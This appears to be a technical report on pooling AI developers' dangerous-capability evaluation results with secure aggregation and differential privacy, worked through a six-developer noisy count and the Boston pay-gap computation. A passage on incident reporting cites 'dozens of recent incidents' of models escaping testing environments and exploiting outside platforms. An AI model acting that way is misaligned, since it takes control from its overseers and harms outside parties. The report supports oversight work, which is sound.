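# Pooling dangerous-capability evaluation results across AI developers with secure aggregation and differential privacy

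## Why developers might pool evaluation results, and what the two techniques protect

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests on their own systems and keep much of what they find private. Secure aggregation and differential privacy could together let several developers publish one shared statistic while each keeps its own result private. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to add up the developers' numbers without revealing any individual number. Differential privacy adds random noise to the published statistic so that readers learn little from it about any one developer.

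### What a developer could contribute

Developers test their models in many ways. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a US House subcommittee, describes automated benchmarks, expert-led exercises, red-teaming (people attack a model to find its weak points) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves its users' work. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. For pooling, the test method matters less than the form of the result, which is usually a yes or no, a score, or a count.

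The yes-or-no answers record whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Many developers publish safety policies that name such thresholds and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. California's frontier AI law of 2025, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, including whether it reached any risk thresholds, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. For models that a company uses only internally, the statute (reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack) provides for confidential summaries of risk assessments to be sent to a state office. A pooled yes-or-no count would therefore add the most information about models that the public has not yet seen.

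Scores give more detail. Meserole cited CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task on it. An average of several developers' scores is meaningful only if they all ran the same test in the same way, including the same tools and number of attempts. Otherwise, the average mixes differences between models with differences between test set-ups.

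Incident counts have a similar weakness. Under SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the Frontier Model Forum warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies can interpret a loose definition differently. When they do, their reports can't be compared, and adding the counts together doesn't fix the problem.

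### What a pooled figure adds

Suppose a developer finds that its newest unreleased model gives real help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. From that result alone, it can't tell whether it is ahead of its rivals, whether its test is too easy, or whether the whole industry has reached the same point. If it learned that five of six developers had crossed the same threshold, it would know that its own model was not an outlier. The sixth developer, whose model had not crossed it, would have a reason to check whether its test had drawn out everything the model could do.

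Pooled results would help governments mostly with deciding when to act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait, while companies hold much of the expertise that would help them choose. A count of how many developers have crossed a threshold is directly relevant to that choice, because a capability that one company has reached calls for a different response from one that all of them have. The count doesn't help a regulator who wants to stop a particular model, because it doesn't identify which developers crossed the threshold.

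Incident figures would serve a similar purpose. In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed wider incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). His office pointed to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. "Dozens" is enough to raise an alarm, but legislators need a count with a fixed definition and a fixed period to tell whether the rate is rising.

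It is less clear that pooling would benefit the public. Meserole argued that the hacking abilities of the 2026 models had followed a long-standing trend and that policymakers had little awareness of it. One of his examples was researchers' early 2025 forecast that scores on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models reached around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. All of those numbers were public and anyone could have extrapolated from them, so a lack of pooling can't explain why so few people did. But Meserole also noted that many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that so many models score near the top that the results no longer distinguish them. The informative results will then come from harder tests, and developers have more reason to keep those results private.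 Pooling is therefore worthwhile mainly for results that would otherwise stay unpublished.

### Why developers withhold raw findings

Sharing loses its value quickly, in the Frontier Model Forum's account, if participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

The competitive worry is strongest before a model's release, when a score on a hard test gives rivals a preview of the product. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorted information by how freely government AI safety institutes should share it with their foreign counterparts. She put evaluation results shared before a model's deployment in the most restricted tier, with model weights and proprietary data sets, and the same results shared after deployment in a "gray area". She was writing about governments, but the commercial reasoning also applies to companies, and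 it suggests that a pool could reduce the competitive risk by waiting until the models are released.

Liability is a different concern because it arises from a record of what a company knew. After an attack, a plaintiff or regulator would look for internal findings that a model could help an attacker. The Forum's brief adds that if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, companies will "rationally limit what they share". Antitrust law also deters sharing, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another.

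Sharing full evaluation results could also reveal hazardous detail. Testers have to develop methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous behaviour, and Thurnherr points out that these methods could help someone misuse the model if they leaked. A sum of yes-or-no answers does not include them. But she also notes that results alone can steer a rival or a malicious group toward a line of work it had not thought promising, and pooling does not prevent this. Learning that most leading models can now do something dangerous is a hint of this kind, however well the statistic hides the contributors. The developers would therefore have to decide whether a question is safe to answer in public before they computed anything.

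### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers already share some findings. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, after a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy. A dangerous-capability result would belong in this third category. Only members may take part, and they may use what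 they receive for nine listed safety and security purposes, including informing their own evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which recipients can use to fix their own defences. The update included no evaluation results and no figure for how much the members had exchanged. The Forum also planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership, and to circulate tools too sensitive to publish. The agreement gives developers a confidential channel and a legal basis for using it, but recipients can read whatever is shared, so it doesn't help a developer that is unwilling to show its rivals a particular score.

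The agreement also gives an idea of how large a pool could be. Meserole's testimony in June 2026 named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta were the last to join, in May 2024, going by the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Other groupings are no bigger. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that leaders of six companies signed that September's accord, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose firms are not in the Forum. Adding those two firms to the Forum's six would make a pool of eight. Differential privacy works best with thousands or millions of people, where one person's record barely changes the total. In a pool of six, each developer supplies a sixth of the data, and the members' identities are public.

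### Keeping the inputs secret

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a vocabulary for problems of this sort. It defines structured transparency as arranging a flow of information to follow rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when, and for what use. Its example is a secret ballot, in which the public learns the vote count but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

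They trace most of the difficulty to three problems, and pooling runs into all of them. The copy problem is that once a developer hands over a result, it can't control what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem is that a useful fact often comes attached to others. For example, a threshold result is hard to trust without the test details that its owner most wants to hide. The usual remedy is to let a trusted outsider look at everything and publish a summary, as developers do when they open their systems to an independent evaluator such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. That creates the recursive oversight problem, because the outsider now knows more than anyone else and someone has to watch it too.

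Secure multiparty computation removes the need for the outsider. *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which several parties jointly compute a function of their inputs while keeping those inputs private. Each party learns only the output and what it can infer from the output and its own input. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the output is a sum. Many versions rely on secret sharing, in which each developer splits its number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different parties. A few pieces reveal nothing about the number, but the parties can each add up the pieces they hold and then combine their subtotals to get the true total.

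The guarantee depends on how many participants collude by combining what they know to work out someone else's input. For general functions, the classic protocol that the paper describes works with N parties, of whom up to T may collude, as long as N ≥ 2T + 1, so six developers could tolerate two colluders. Protocols that only compute sums can tolerate more. But no protocol can stop five developers from combining their numbers and subtracting them from the published total to find the sixth developer's number.

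### Keeping the output from giving the inputs away

Subtraction of that kind doesn't require breaking any cryptography, because secure aggregation provides only input privacy. Trask and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which means that nobody else sees a contributor's data during the computation, from output privacy, which means that nobody can work back from the published result to the data.

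A total can reveal individual answers even when the protocol that computes it works perfectly. For example, six developers could each answer whether their newest model has crossed a given threshold, without seeing one another's answers. If the result is "6 of 6" or "0 of 6", every reader knows what every developer answered. If it is "5 of 6", outsiders can't tell which developer said no, but that developer knows that all five of its rivals said yes.

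Differential privacy deals with this by making the output partly random. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Let M be a procedure that takes the contributors' data and returns a noisy statistic. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ only in one contributor's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if

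Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one developer's answer alters the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 0 the output has the same distribution whatever anyone contributes, so it is perfectly private but useless.

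The factor limits what a reader can learn. Suppose a reader already knows five of the six answers and thinks the sixth is equally likely to be yes or no. After seeing a statistic with ε = 0.1, the reader can be at most about 52% sure of the sixth answer. The limit rises to about 73% with ε = 1 and above 99% with ε = 5, which leaves almost no protection.

The amount of noise required for a given ε depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one developer's data can change its exact value. One developer can change a count of yes answers by at most 1, and the average of six scores on a scale from 0 to 100 by nearly 17 points. An incident count has no upper limit, so its sensitivity is unlimited until the developers agree on a cap. The total then excludes any incidents above the cap.

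A value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy, the piece of data whose change the guarantee covers. If the unit is a single test trial, a little noise is enough, because one trial among thousands barely affects the result. But that noise hides only the trial and leaves the developer's overall score exposed. If the unit is one model and a developer contributes results for three, the bound for the developer as a whole is 3ε. Developers worried about rivals and lawsuits need the unit to be the whole developer, which requires the most noise.

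With differential privacy alone, whoever collects the six answers and adds noise to their sum sees every answer. Each developer could instead add enough noise to protect its own answer before sending it, but the total would be much noisier. Combining the two techniques avoids both problems. The developers compute the sum under encryption or in secret-shared pieces, add the noise before anyone can read the sum, and publish only the noisy figure.

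California will soon publish pooled incident data without using either technique. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office reads the individual reports, so developers have no input privacy against the state. Output privacy depends on officials' judgement about what to omit. That judgement may be good, but the statute sets no bound like ε that a developer could check beforehand, and with so few large developers, removing names may not hide much.

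Neither technique ensures that a developer's contribution is true. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the same framework to AI and adds what it calls the edit problem. Whoever holds information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way of knowing. Secrecy makes this worse because nobody can notice that a developer's answer is false if they can't see it.

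### No deployed system yet

A search of research papers posted since January 2025 found no deployed system that combines secure aggregation and differential privacy for AI evaluation results, though one could exist without a public description. The combination is familiar in other fields. *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?* (2025) describes a pipeline for survival estimates that uses multiparty computation for aggregation and calibrated noise to protect the published result. *SoK* (2026) surveys the combination for collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together.

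The closest work on AI evaluations uses secure enclaves, hardware-isolated areas of a computer that can prove which code they ran on data their operator cannot read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and the non-profit OpenMined, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) tested a proprietary Google model against private benchmark questions. In both cases, one evaluator tested one developer's model, so there were no results from different developers to combine.

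## Six developers compute one noisy count

This example is invented, since nobody appears to have pooled evaluation results in this way. Six developers, A to F, have each tested their newest model against the same capability threshold. Each holds one bit, which is 1 if its model crossed the threshold and 0 if not. A, B, D and F hold a 1, and C and E hold a 0. They want to publish the number of models that crossed, which is 4, without showing their own bits to anyone. We assume that all six answer truthfully, which the cryptography here can't check.

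### Splitting six answers into shares

The developers use additive secret sharing and do their arithmetic modulo 101, a prime number. That means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 100 + 5 becomes 4. (Any modulus above 6 would work for this sum. Primes are customary because some other kinds of secret sharing need them.)

To split its bit, A picks five numbers at random between 0 and 100, then chooses a sixth so that the sum of all six leaves its bit as the remainder when divided by 101. A picks 17, 88, 42, 5 and 63, which add up to 215. The sixth number has to be 89, because 215 + 89 = 304, which is three times 101 with 1 left over. A keeps the 17 and sends each of the other developers one of the remaining numbers over a private channel. The others split their bits in the same way. In the table below, each row shows how one developer split its bit, and each column shows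 the numbers one developer holds afterward.

| Bit | A holds | B holds | C holds | D holds | E holds | F holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 17 | 88 | 42 | 5 | 63 | 89 |
| B: 1 | 70 | 23 | 91 | 36 | 8 | 76 |
| C: 0 | 54 | 12 | 99 | 30 | 77 | 31 |
| D: 1 | 3 | 66 | 48 | 95 | 20 | 72 |
| E: 0 | 81 | 40 | 15 | 62 | 58 | 47 |
| F: 1 | 29 | 94 | 7 | 51 | 86 | 37 |
| Subtotal | 52 | 20 | 100 | 77 | 9 | 49 |

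Each developer adds up its column and announces the remainder after dividing by 101. The six remainders add up to 307, which is three times 101 with 4 left over, so the count is 4.

A sees only its own row, its own column and the six announced subtotals. It sees just one number from B's row, the 70, which B would have been equally likely to send if its bit had been 0. An outsider sees only the subtotals, which are random except that they add up to 4.

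If B, C, D, E and F collude against A, they can work out A's bit once A announces its subtotal. Suppose the five shares of A's bit that they hold leave a remainder of 85. The share that A kept is then 17 if its bit is 1 and 16 if its bit is 0, and from those five shares alone, both are equally likely. A then announces a subtotal of 52. The colluders know that the numbers they sent to A add up to 35, so A's own share is 17 and its bit is 1.

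The colluders could have learned this without the shares. Their own bits add up to 3 and the published count is 4, so A must have crossed. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) gives the usual standard for a secure protocol, under which taking part should be equivalent to handing the inputs to a trusted party who announces only the result. This has to hold for any group of colluders up to an agreed size. The sharing scheme meets that standard even against five colluders, provided everyone follows the steps.

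### What the exact count gives away

Even if a trusted party announced only the exact count, 4, it would reveal information about individual developers' results. C knows that its own model did not cross the threshold, so it learns that four of its five rivals' models did. If C and E share their results with each other, they learn that all four of the other models crossed, because theirs are the only two that did not.

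Like the unanimous counts and the "5 of 6" already described, a count of 1 reveals answers without any collusion. The developer that crossed the threshold learns that no other did, which might be commercially valuable information.

If each answer were an independent coin flip, the count would be 0 or 6 only 3% of the time and 1 or 5 another 19%. If each developer instead has a 90% chance of having crossed the threshold, the count is 6 with probability 53% and 5 with probability 35%, so at least one developer learns every rival's answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The exact count therefore reveals the most when nearly all the models are on the same side of the threshold. Real results also tend to be correlated, which makes unanimity even more likely.

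Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this kind of leak for average salaries. They divided the participants into attackers, a target and "spectators", whose unknown salaries are all that hides the target's. An attacker's own salary doesn't help hide it, because the attacker can subtract it from the total. With only two participants, one can calculate the other's salary exactly. With salaries modelled on real data, revealing the average reduced the initial uncertainty about the target's salary by less than 5% when there were five spectators. Limiting the reduction to 1% took 24 spectators.

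An exact total removes a larger share of the attacker's uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer than about a salary, because there is less uncertainty to begin with. With one attacker, one target and four spectators, and every answer equally likely to be yes or no, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty about the target. The exact count removes about 0.17 bits of it on average, or 17%. The loss in bits is almost the same for a salary with four spectators.

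If all the other developers collude, they can subtract their own contributions from the total, and the remaining developer loses all its privacy. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same subtraction for securely averaged machine-learning models. With six AI developers, collusion might not be necessary, because anyone can do the subtraction if five of them publish their threshold results in their models' safety reports.

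### Adding geometric noise

To blunt the subtraction, the developers add a random whole number Z to the true count before anyone can read it. A standard choice is the geometric mechanism, which Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, define by

P(Z = z) = ((1 − α)/(1 + α)) · α^|z|, with α = e^−ε.

Each step away from zero multiplies the probability by α. At ε = 1, α is about 0.37, so the noise is 0 with probability 46%, +1 or −1 with probability 17% each, and +2 or −2 with probability 6% each. The fraction in front makes the probabilities add up to 1, since 1 + 2(α + α² + α³ + …) = (1 + α)/(1 − α).

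This mechanism satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Suppose A's bit changed from 1 to 0, so that the true count fell from 4 to 3. To publish some number r, the noise would now have to be r − 3 instead of r − 4. Their absolute values always differ by exactly 1, so the probability of publishing r changes by a factor of exactly e^ε, up or down, which is the largest change the definition allows.

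The published count is exactly right when Z = 0. The probability of that is

P(Z = 0) = (1 − e^−ε)/(1 + e^−ε).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(ε/2) gives

(e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2))/(e^(ε/2) + e^(−ε/2)) = tanh(ε/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The count is therefore exact 46% of the time at ε = 1 and 91% of the time at ε = 3.

The noise, Z, is split into six shares like the bits. Suppose Z is −1, which is the same as 100 modulo 101. Its shares might be 44, 9, 73, 60, 31 and 85. Each developer adds one share to its column before announcing its subtotal, and the subtotals become 96, 29, 72, 36, 40 and 33. These add up to 306, which is 3 modulo 101, so the developers publish "3". No developer may know Z, because it could then subtract Z from the published count to get the true one. If each developer contributes a piece of the noise, colluders can remove their own pieces, as *Revisiting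 Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) warns.

Sometimes the noisy count is impossible, such as −1 or 8. With a true count of 4 and ε = 1, this happens about 4% of the time. Readers can treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 6 as 6. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the noisy count, which everyone already has.

The noise makes the biggest difference to a unanimous result. Suppose an outsider initially thinks each developer is equally likely to have crossed or not, independently of the others. From an exact count of 6, the outsider would know that all six had crossed. From a noisy count of 6 at ε = 1, the outsider would be only 73% confident that any given developer had crossed, and 15% confident that all six had. At ε = 3 those figures are 95% and 75%, so publishing a noisy 6 exposes the developers almost as much as publishing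 an exact one.

### What a well-informed rival learns

Suppose an attacker knows the other five bits and wants to learn A's. Those five bits add up to 3, so the true count is 4 if A crossed and 3 if it did not. The attacker initially puts the probability that A crossed at 50%.

Any published number of 4 or more is e^ε times as likely if A crossed as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees such a number is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) confident that A crossed, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. Any published number of 3 or less gives the same confidence that A did not cross. In the example, A crossed but the developers published "3", so at ε = 1 the attacker is 73% confident in the wrong conclusion. At that ε, the attacker is wrong 27% of the time.

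| ε | Published count is exact | Published count is within 1 | Attacker's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 54% | 62% |
| 1 | 46% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 76% | 97% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The second and last columns have a fixed relationship. If the count is exact with probability p, the attacker's confidence is (1 + p)/2. For geometric noise, this follows from the formulas:

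(1 + p)/2 = ½ · (1 + (1 − α)/(1 + α)) = 1/(1 + α) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

A more general proof shows that a cleverer distribution for the noise wouldn't help. Let the attacker guess "yes" whenever the published number is 4 or more and "no" otherwise. If A crossed, the guess is right when Z ≥ 0. If A did not cross, it is right when Z ≤ 0. Since the two cases are equally likely, the attacker is right with probability

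½ · (P(Z ≥ 0) + P(Z ≤ 0)) = ½ · (1 + P(Z = 0)) = (1 + p)/2.

The middle step holds because the two events together cover every possible value of Z and overlap only at Z = 0. The proof works for any noise distribution, provided the noise is a whole number drawn independently of the answers. It doesn't use the definition of differential privacy, so the result still holds if that definition is relaxed. If the published count is right more than half the time, a rival who knows the other five answers will guess the sixth correctly more than 75% of the time, and if the count is right 90% of the time, the rival will be right 95% of the time.

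An attacker may start with a belief other than 50%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows every record but one and is guessing whether the last one is present. It proves that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on that attacker's final belief, whatever the starting belief. By the same formula, an attacker who starts out 5% sure that A crossed can become at most 13% sure at ε = 1 and at most 51% sure at ε = 3. The largest possible jump at ε = 3 is from 18% to 82%. In one of the paper's examples, which is almost the same as this one, employees answer yes or no about whether their manager supports them, and the manager may already know how all but one will answer. The example uses about ε = 0.1, which keeps a manager who starts at 50% between 48% and 52%. With six developers, that setting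 would give the right count one time in twenty.

A rival that knows only its own answer learns much less. From an exact count of 4, B would conclude that each of its rivals had a 60% chance of having crossed, and from the noisy "3" it would conclude 44%. Neither estimate reveals much about any one rival. So whether the developers need strong noise depends on how likely someone is to know nearly all the other answers. This is usually far-fetched in a pool of thousands of people, but it seems quite plausible, for outsiders and rivals alike, in a pool of six well-known companies, some of which publish their results.

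### Why better cryptography doesn't help

The proof doesn't depend on how the developers computed the count. The attacker used only the published number and five known bits, and would have had both even if a trusted person had added up the answers. Beimel and colleagues separate the decision of what to compute, such as an exact or a noisy count, from the decision of how to compute it, such as with secret sharing or a trusted party. Cryptography can make the computation as good as one done by a trusted party, but it can't reduce what the result itself reveals.

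If the noisy count is ε-differentially private and the protocol is secure against t colluders, everything those colluders see during the protocol is also ε-differentially private with respect to the other developers. If the protocol's security relies on a hard mathematical problem, this holds only against attackers with limited computing power. The developers therefore keep the ε they chose, but a better protocol can't improve it.

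Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, put the same limit in terms of a statistical test. An attacker guessing a secret bit can make a false alarm, by guessing "yes" when the answer is no, or a missed detection, by guessing "no" when it is yes. Differential privacy requires that

P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1,

and that the same holds with the two errors swapped. At ε = 1, an attacker who makes both errors equally often must make each at least 27% of the time. The guessing rule above has exactly those error rates against geometric noise. The limit concerns only the probabilities of the published numbers, so two protocols that publish the same noisy count leave an attacker who sees only that count with the same errors.

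Many new protocols still output the exact total. *Combinatorial Privacy* (Vepakomma, 2026) presents one that counts the ones in many parties' private strings of bits. It hides each string in a matrix mixed with random decoys, and the server that computes the total learns nothing else. The security model assumes that participants don't share their data with each other. If five developers did, they could subtract their answers from the exact total to learn the sixth developer's answer.

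Changing the noise mechanism would not help much either. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, for a single count and a given ε, no differentially private mechanism serves any user better than the geometric one. This holds whatever the user already believes and however they weigh errors, as long as they never prefer a bigger error to a smaller one. The user may have to reinterpret the published number in light of their beliefs, as readers do when they treat 8 as 6. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010) studies the same problem for users who judge a mechanism by its worst case.

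For six developers, no mechanism with ε = 1 can guarantee the right count with probability above 47.5%, and plain geometric noise already achieves 46.2%. To derive the limit, suppose a mechanism returns the right count with probability at least p, whatever the true count is. Changing one developer's answer can reduce the probability of any output by at most a factor of α = e⁻¹. So when the true count is 3, the mechanism must return 2 and 4 with probability at least αp each, 1 and 5 with probability at least α²p each, and 0 and 6 with probability at least α³p each. The probabilities of all seven counts sum to at most 1, so p is at most 1/(1 + 2α + 2α² + 2α³), or 47.5%.

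Cryptography does make the count more accurate than it would be without a protocol. Each developer could protect itself by flipping its own bit with probability 27% and publishing the result, a method known as randomized response. At ε = 1 this gives the same bound on what anyone can learn, and readers can estimate the count by correcting for the expected number of flips. The error of that estimate has a standard deviation of 2.35, compared with 1.36 for geometric noise added inside a secure protocol. With n developers, the first is √(n/2) times the second for any ε. Beimel and colleagues proved that an error growing roughly with √n is unavoidable when parties send noisy answers to an untrusted collector in a few rounds.

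With 5,000 contributors, randomized response has 50 times the error of the noisy total, so secure aggregation is clearly worth the effort. With six, it has only 1.7 times the error. Randomized response also needs no protocol and no trust in anyone, so six developers should at least consider it. Its drawback is that every reader's confidence about each developer's answer goes from 50% to 73%, whereas the noisy total usually reveals that much only to someone who already knows the other answers.

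The (1 + p)/2 relationship holds for any number of contributors, but an exact count is less necessary in a larger pool. With six developers, an error of 1 changes the share that crossed by 17 percentage points. With 6,000, noise at ε = 0.1 produces an average error of about 10, which changes the share by 0.2 percentage points. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in medical research, where protecting a whole institution typically reduces accuracy more than protecting one patient does.

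### Thresholds, averages and maximums

The developers could choose a different statistic. The table shows the sensitivity of several and how much noise each needs at ε = 1.

| Statistic | Sensitivity | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number that crossed | 1 | Geometric, exact 46% of the time |
| "At least k crossed", yes or no | 1 | Wrong answer at most 27% of the time |
| Mean of six scores from 0 to 100 | 16.7 | Laplace, scale 16.7 points |
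| Highest of six scores from 0 to 100 | 100 | Laplace, scale 100 points |

An official would want to know at least whether any developer crossed the threshold. An exact answer of no reveals every developer's result, just as a count of 0 does. An answer of yes reveals much less than the count would. For example, a developer that was the only one to cross learns nothing from a yes, but would learn from an exact count of 1 that it was alone.

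Someone who knows five answers can work out the sixth from an exact "at least k" result only if the five contain exactly k − 1 yeses. Otherwise the sixth answer couldn't have changed the result. If the answers were coin flips, this would happen 3% of the time for "at least one" and 31% of the time for "at least three" or "at least four". The exact count always reveals the sixth answer. But computing a threshold without revealing the count requires comparing numbers as well as adding them, so the developers would need general secure multiparty computation. The classic protocol for that tolerates only two colluders out of six.

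If the developers are willing to publish the noisy count, a simpler method is to let readers compare it with k themselves. The chance of a wrong reading is α^d/(1 + α), where d is the number of developers whose answers would have to change to reverse the true result. In the example, four developers crossed, so at ε = 1 a reader has a 98.7% chance of correctly concluding that at least one crossed, a 90% chance for at least three, and a 73% chance for at least four.

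The noisy count is more useful than its 46% accuracy suggests. Beimel and colleagues study a "gap" version of the threshold question, which requires a correct answer only when the count is clearly low or clearly high. The developers might ask whether few models crossed the capability threshold (none or one) or most did (four or more), and accept either answer for two or three. A reader who treats a published count of 2 or less as "few" and anything higher as "most" will be right at least 90% of the time at ε = 1. That might be accurate enough for a government deciding whether a capability is still rare or has become common.

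Averages are much harder to publish accurately because their sensitivity is so large. On a test scored out of 100, one of six developers can shift the mean by up to 16.7 points. The usual noise for a statistic that isn't a whole number comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is e^(−|y|/λ)/(2λ), where the scale λ is the sensitivity divided by ε. The probability that the error exceeds k times λ is e^−k. At ε = 1, the published mean is therefore off by more than 16.7 points 37% of the time and by more than 50 points 5% of the time, which makes it close to worthless. Keeping the error below 5 points 95% of the time would take about 60 developers at ε = 1, or an ε of about 10 with six developers.

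An ε of 10 gives almost no protection to a yes-or-no answer, but it can hide small differences between scores. An attacker who knows the other five scores can subtract them from the published total, which leaves the sixth score plus noise six times as wide as the noise in the mean. Suppose the attacker thinks the sixth score is equally likely to be 70 or 80. These scores are a tenth of the full scale apart, so the probability of any published mean differs between them by a factor of at most e^(ε/10). At ε = 10, the attacker can reach 73% confidence, the same as for a count at ε = 1. If the two possible scores were 30 and 80, the attacker could reach 99%. Developers who only want to hide small leads over their rivals could therefore accept a much larger ε for a mean than for a count.

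They could also reduce the noise by agreeing on a narrower range of scores. If they treat every score below 60 as 60, the sensitivity falls from 16.7 points to 6.7, but the published mean will be too high if several models score below 60. They have to choose the range without looking at the results.

The choice of noise is also less clear-cut for a mean than for a count. Brenner and Nissim (2010), in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, showed that the result about the geometric mechanism essentially applies only to a single count. When people contribute values other than yes or no, or ask for two counts at once, no single mechanism is best for every user. A mechanism that suits a regulator looking for large changes might poorly suit a developer checking whether it is slightly above average.

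Safety officials might want the maximum most, since it shows what the most capable model can do, but it is also the figure least suited to this method. Publishing it exactly reveals one developer's score and tells that developer that no rival has done better. If noise is added, it must be scaled to a sensitivity of 100 points, the whole length of the scale, because five developers might score 0 while the sixth moves from 0 to 100. The privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible set of scores, even though in practice several models may score close to the top, in which case changing one score barely moves the maximum. At ε = 1, the error exceeds 100 points 37% of the time.

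Instead of the maximum, the developers could compute how many models scored at least 80, a count that again has a sensitivity of 1. A second count, of models that scored at least 95, would show more about the top of the range. But the two counts would have to split the privacy allowance, and with ε = 0.5 for each, each would be exact only 24% of the time.

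## The Boston pay-gap study: adding payrolls without seeing them

Since 2015, employers in Greater Boston have added up their payrolls much as the six imaginary developers added up their threshold results. The totals show how much less women earn than men across the area, and no employer has to reveal its own payroll to anyone.

A task force that Mayor Thomas Menino set up in 2013 became the Boston Women's Workforce Council, and employers signed its "100% Talent Compact", which commits them to contribute pay data. The effort stalled because company lawyers "would not let this data leave their companies", as Azer Bestavros, a computer scientist at Boston University, recalled in BU Today's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the outside organisations the council approached did not want to receive the data either,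 because they feared lawsuits against the employers and against themselves. Bestavros's team then offered secure multiparty computation as a way to use the data without anyone outside the companies holding it.

### Masks and masked figures

Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the protocol. Boston University runs the server, and the council receives the result. Each employer totals its workers' pay by gender and job category and enters the totals in a spreadsheet on a web page. For every cell of the spreadsheet:

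1. The employer's browser picks a random number, called a mask, and adds it to the true figure.
2. The browser sends the masked figure to the university's server. It also encrypts the mask so that only the council can read it, and sends that to the server too.
3. The server adds up the masked figures from all the employers.
4. The council downloads this sum and the encrypted masks. It decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the sum.

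If employer i has the figure dᵢ and the mask mᵢ, the council computes Σ(dᵢ + mᵢ) − Σmᵢ = Σdᵢ, the true total. The arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, so a masked figure is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. This is additive secret sharing with two shares instead of six. A hacker who copied the whole server would get only random-looking masked figures and encrypted masks that only the council could decrypt.

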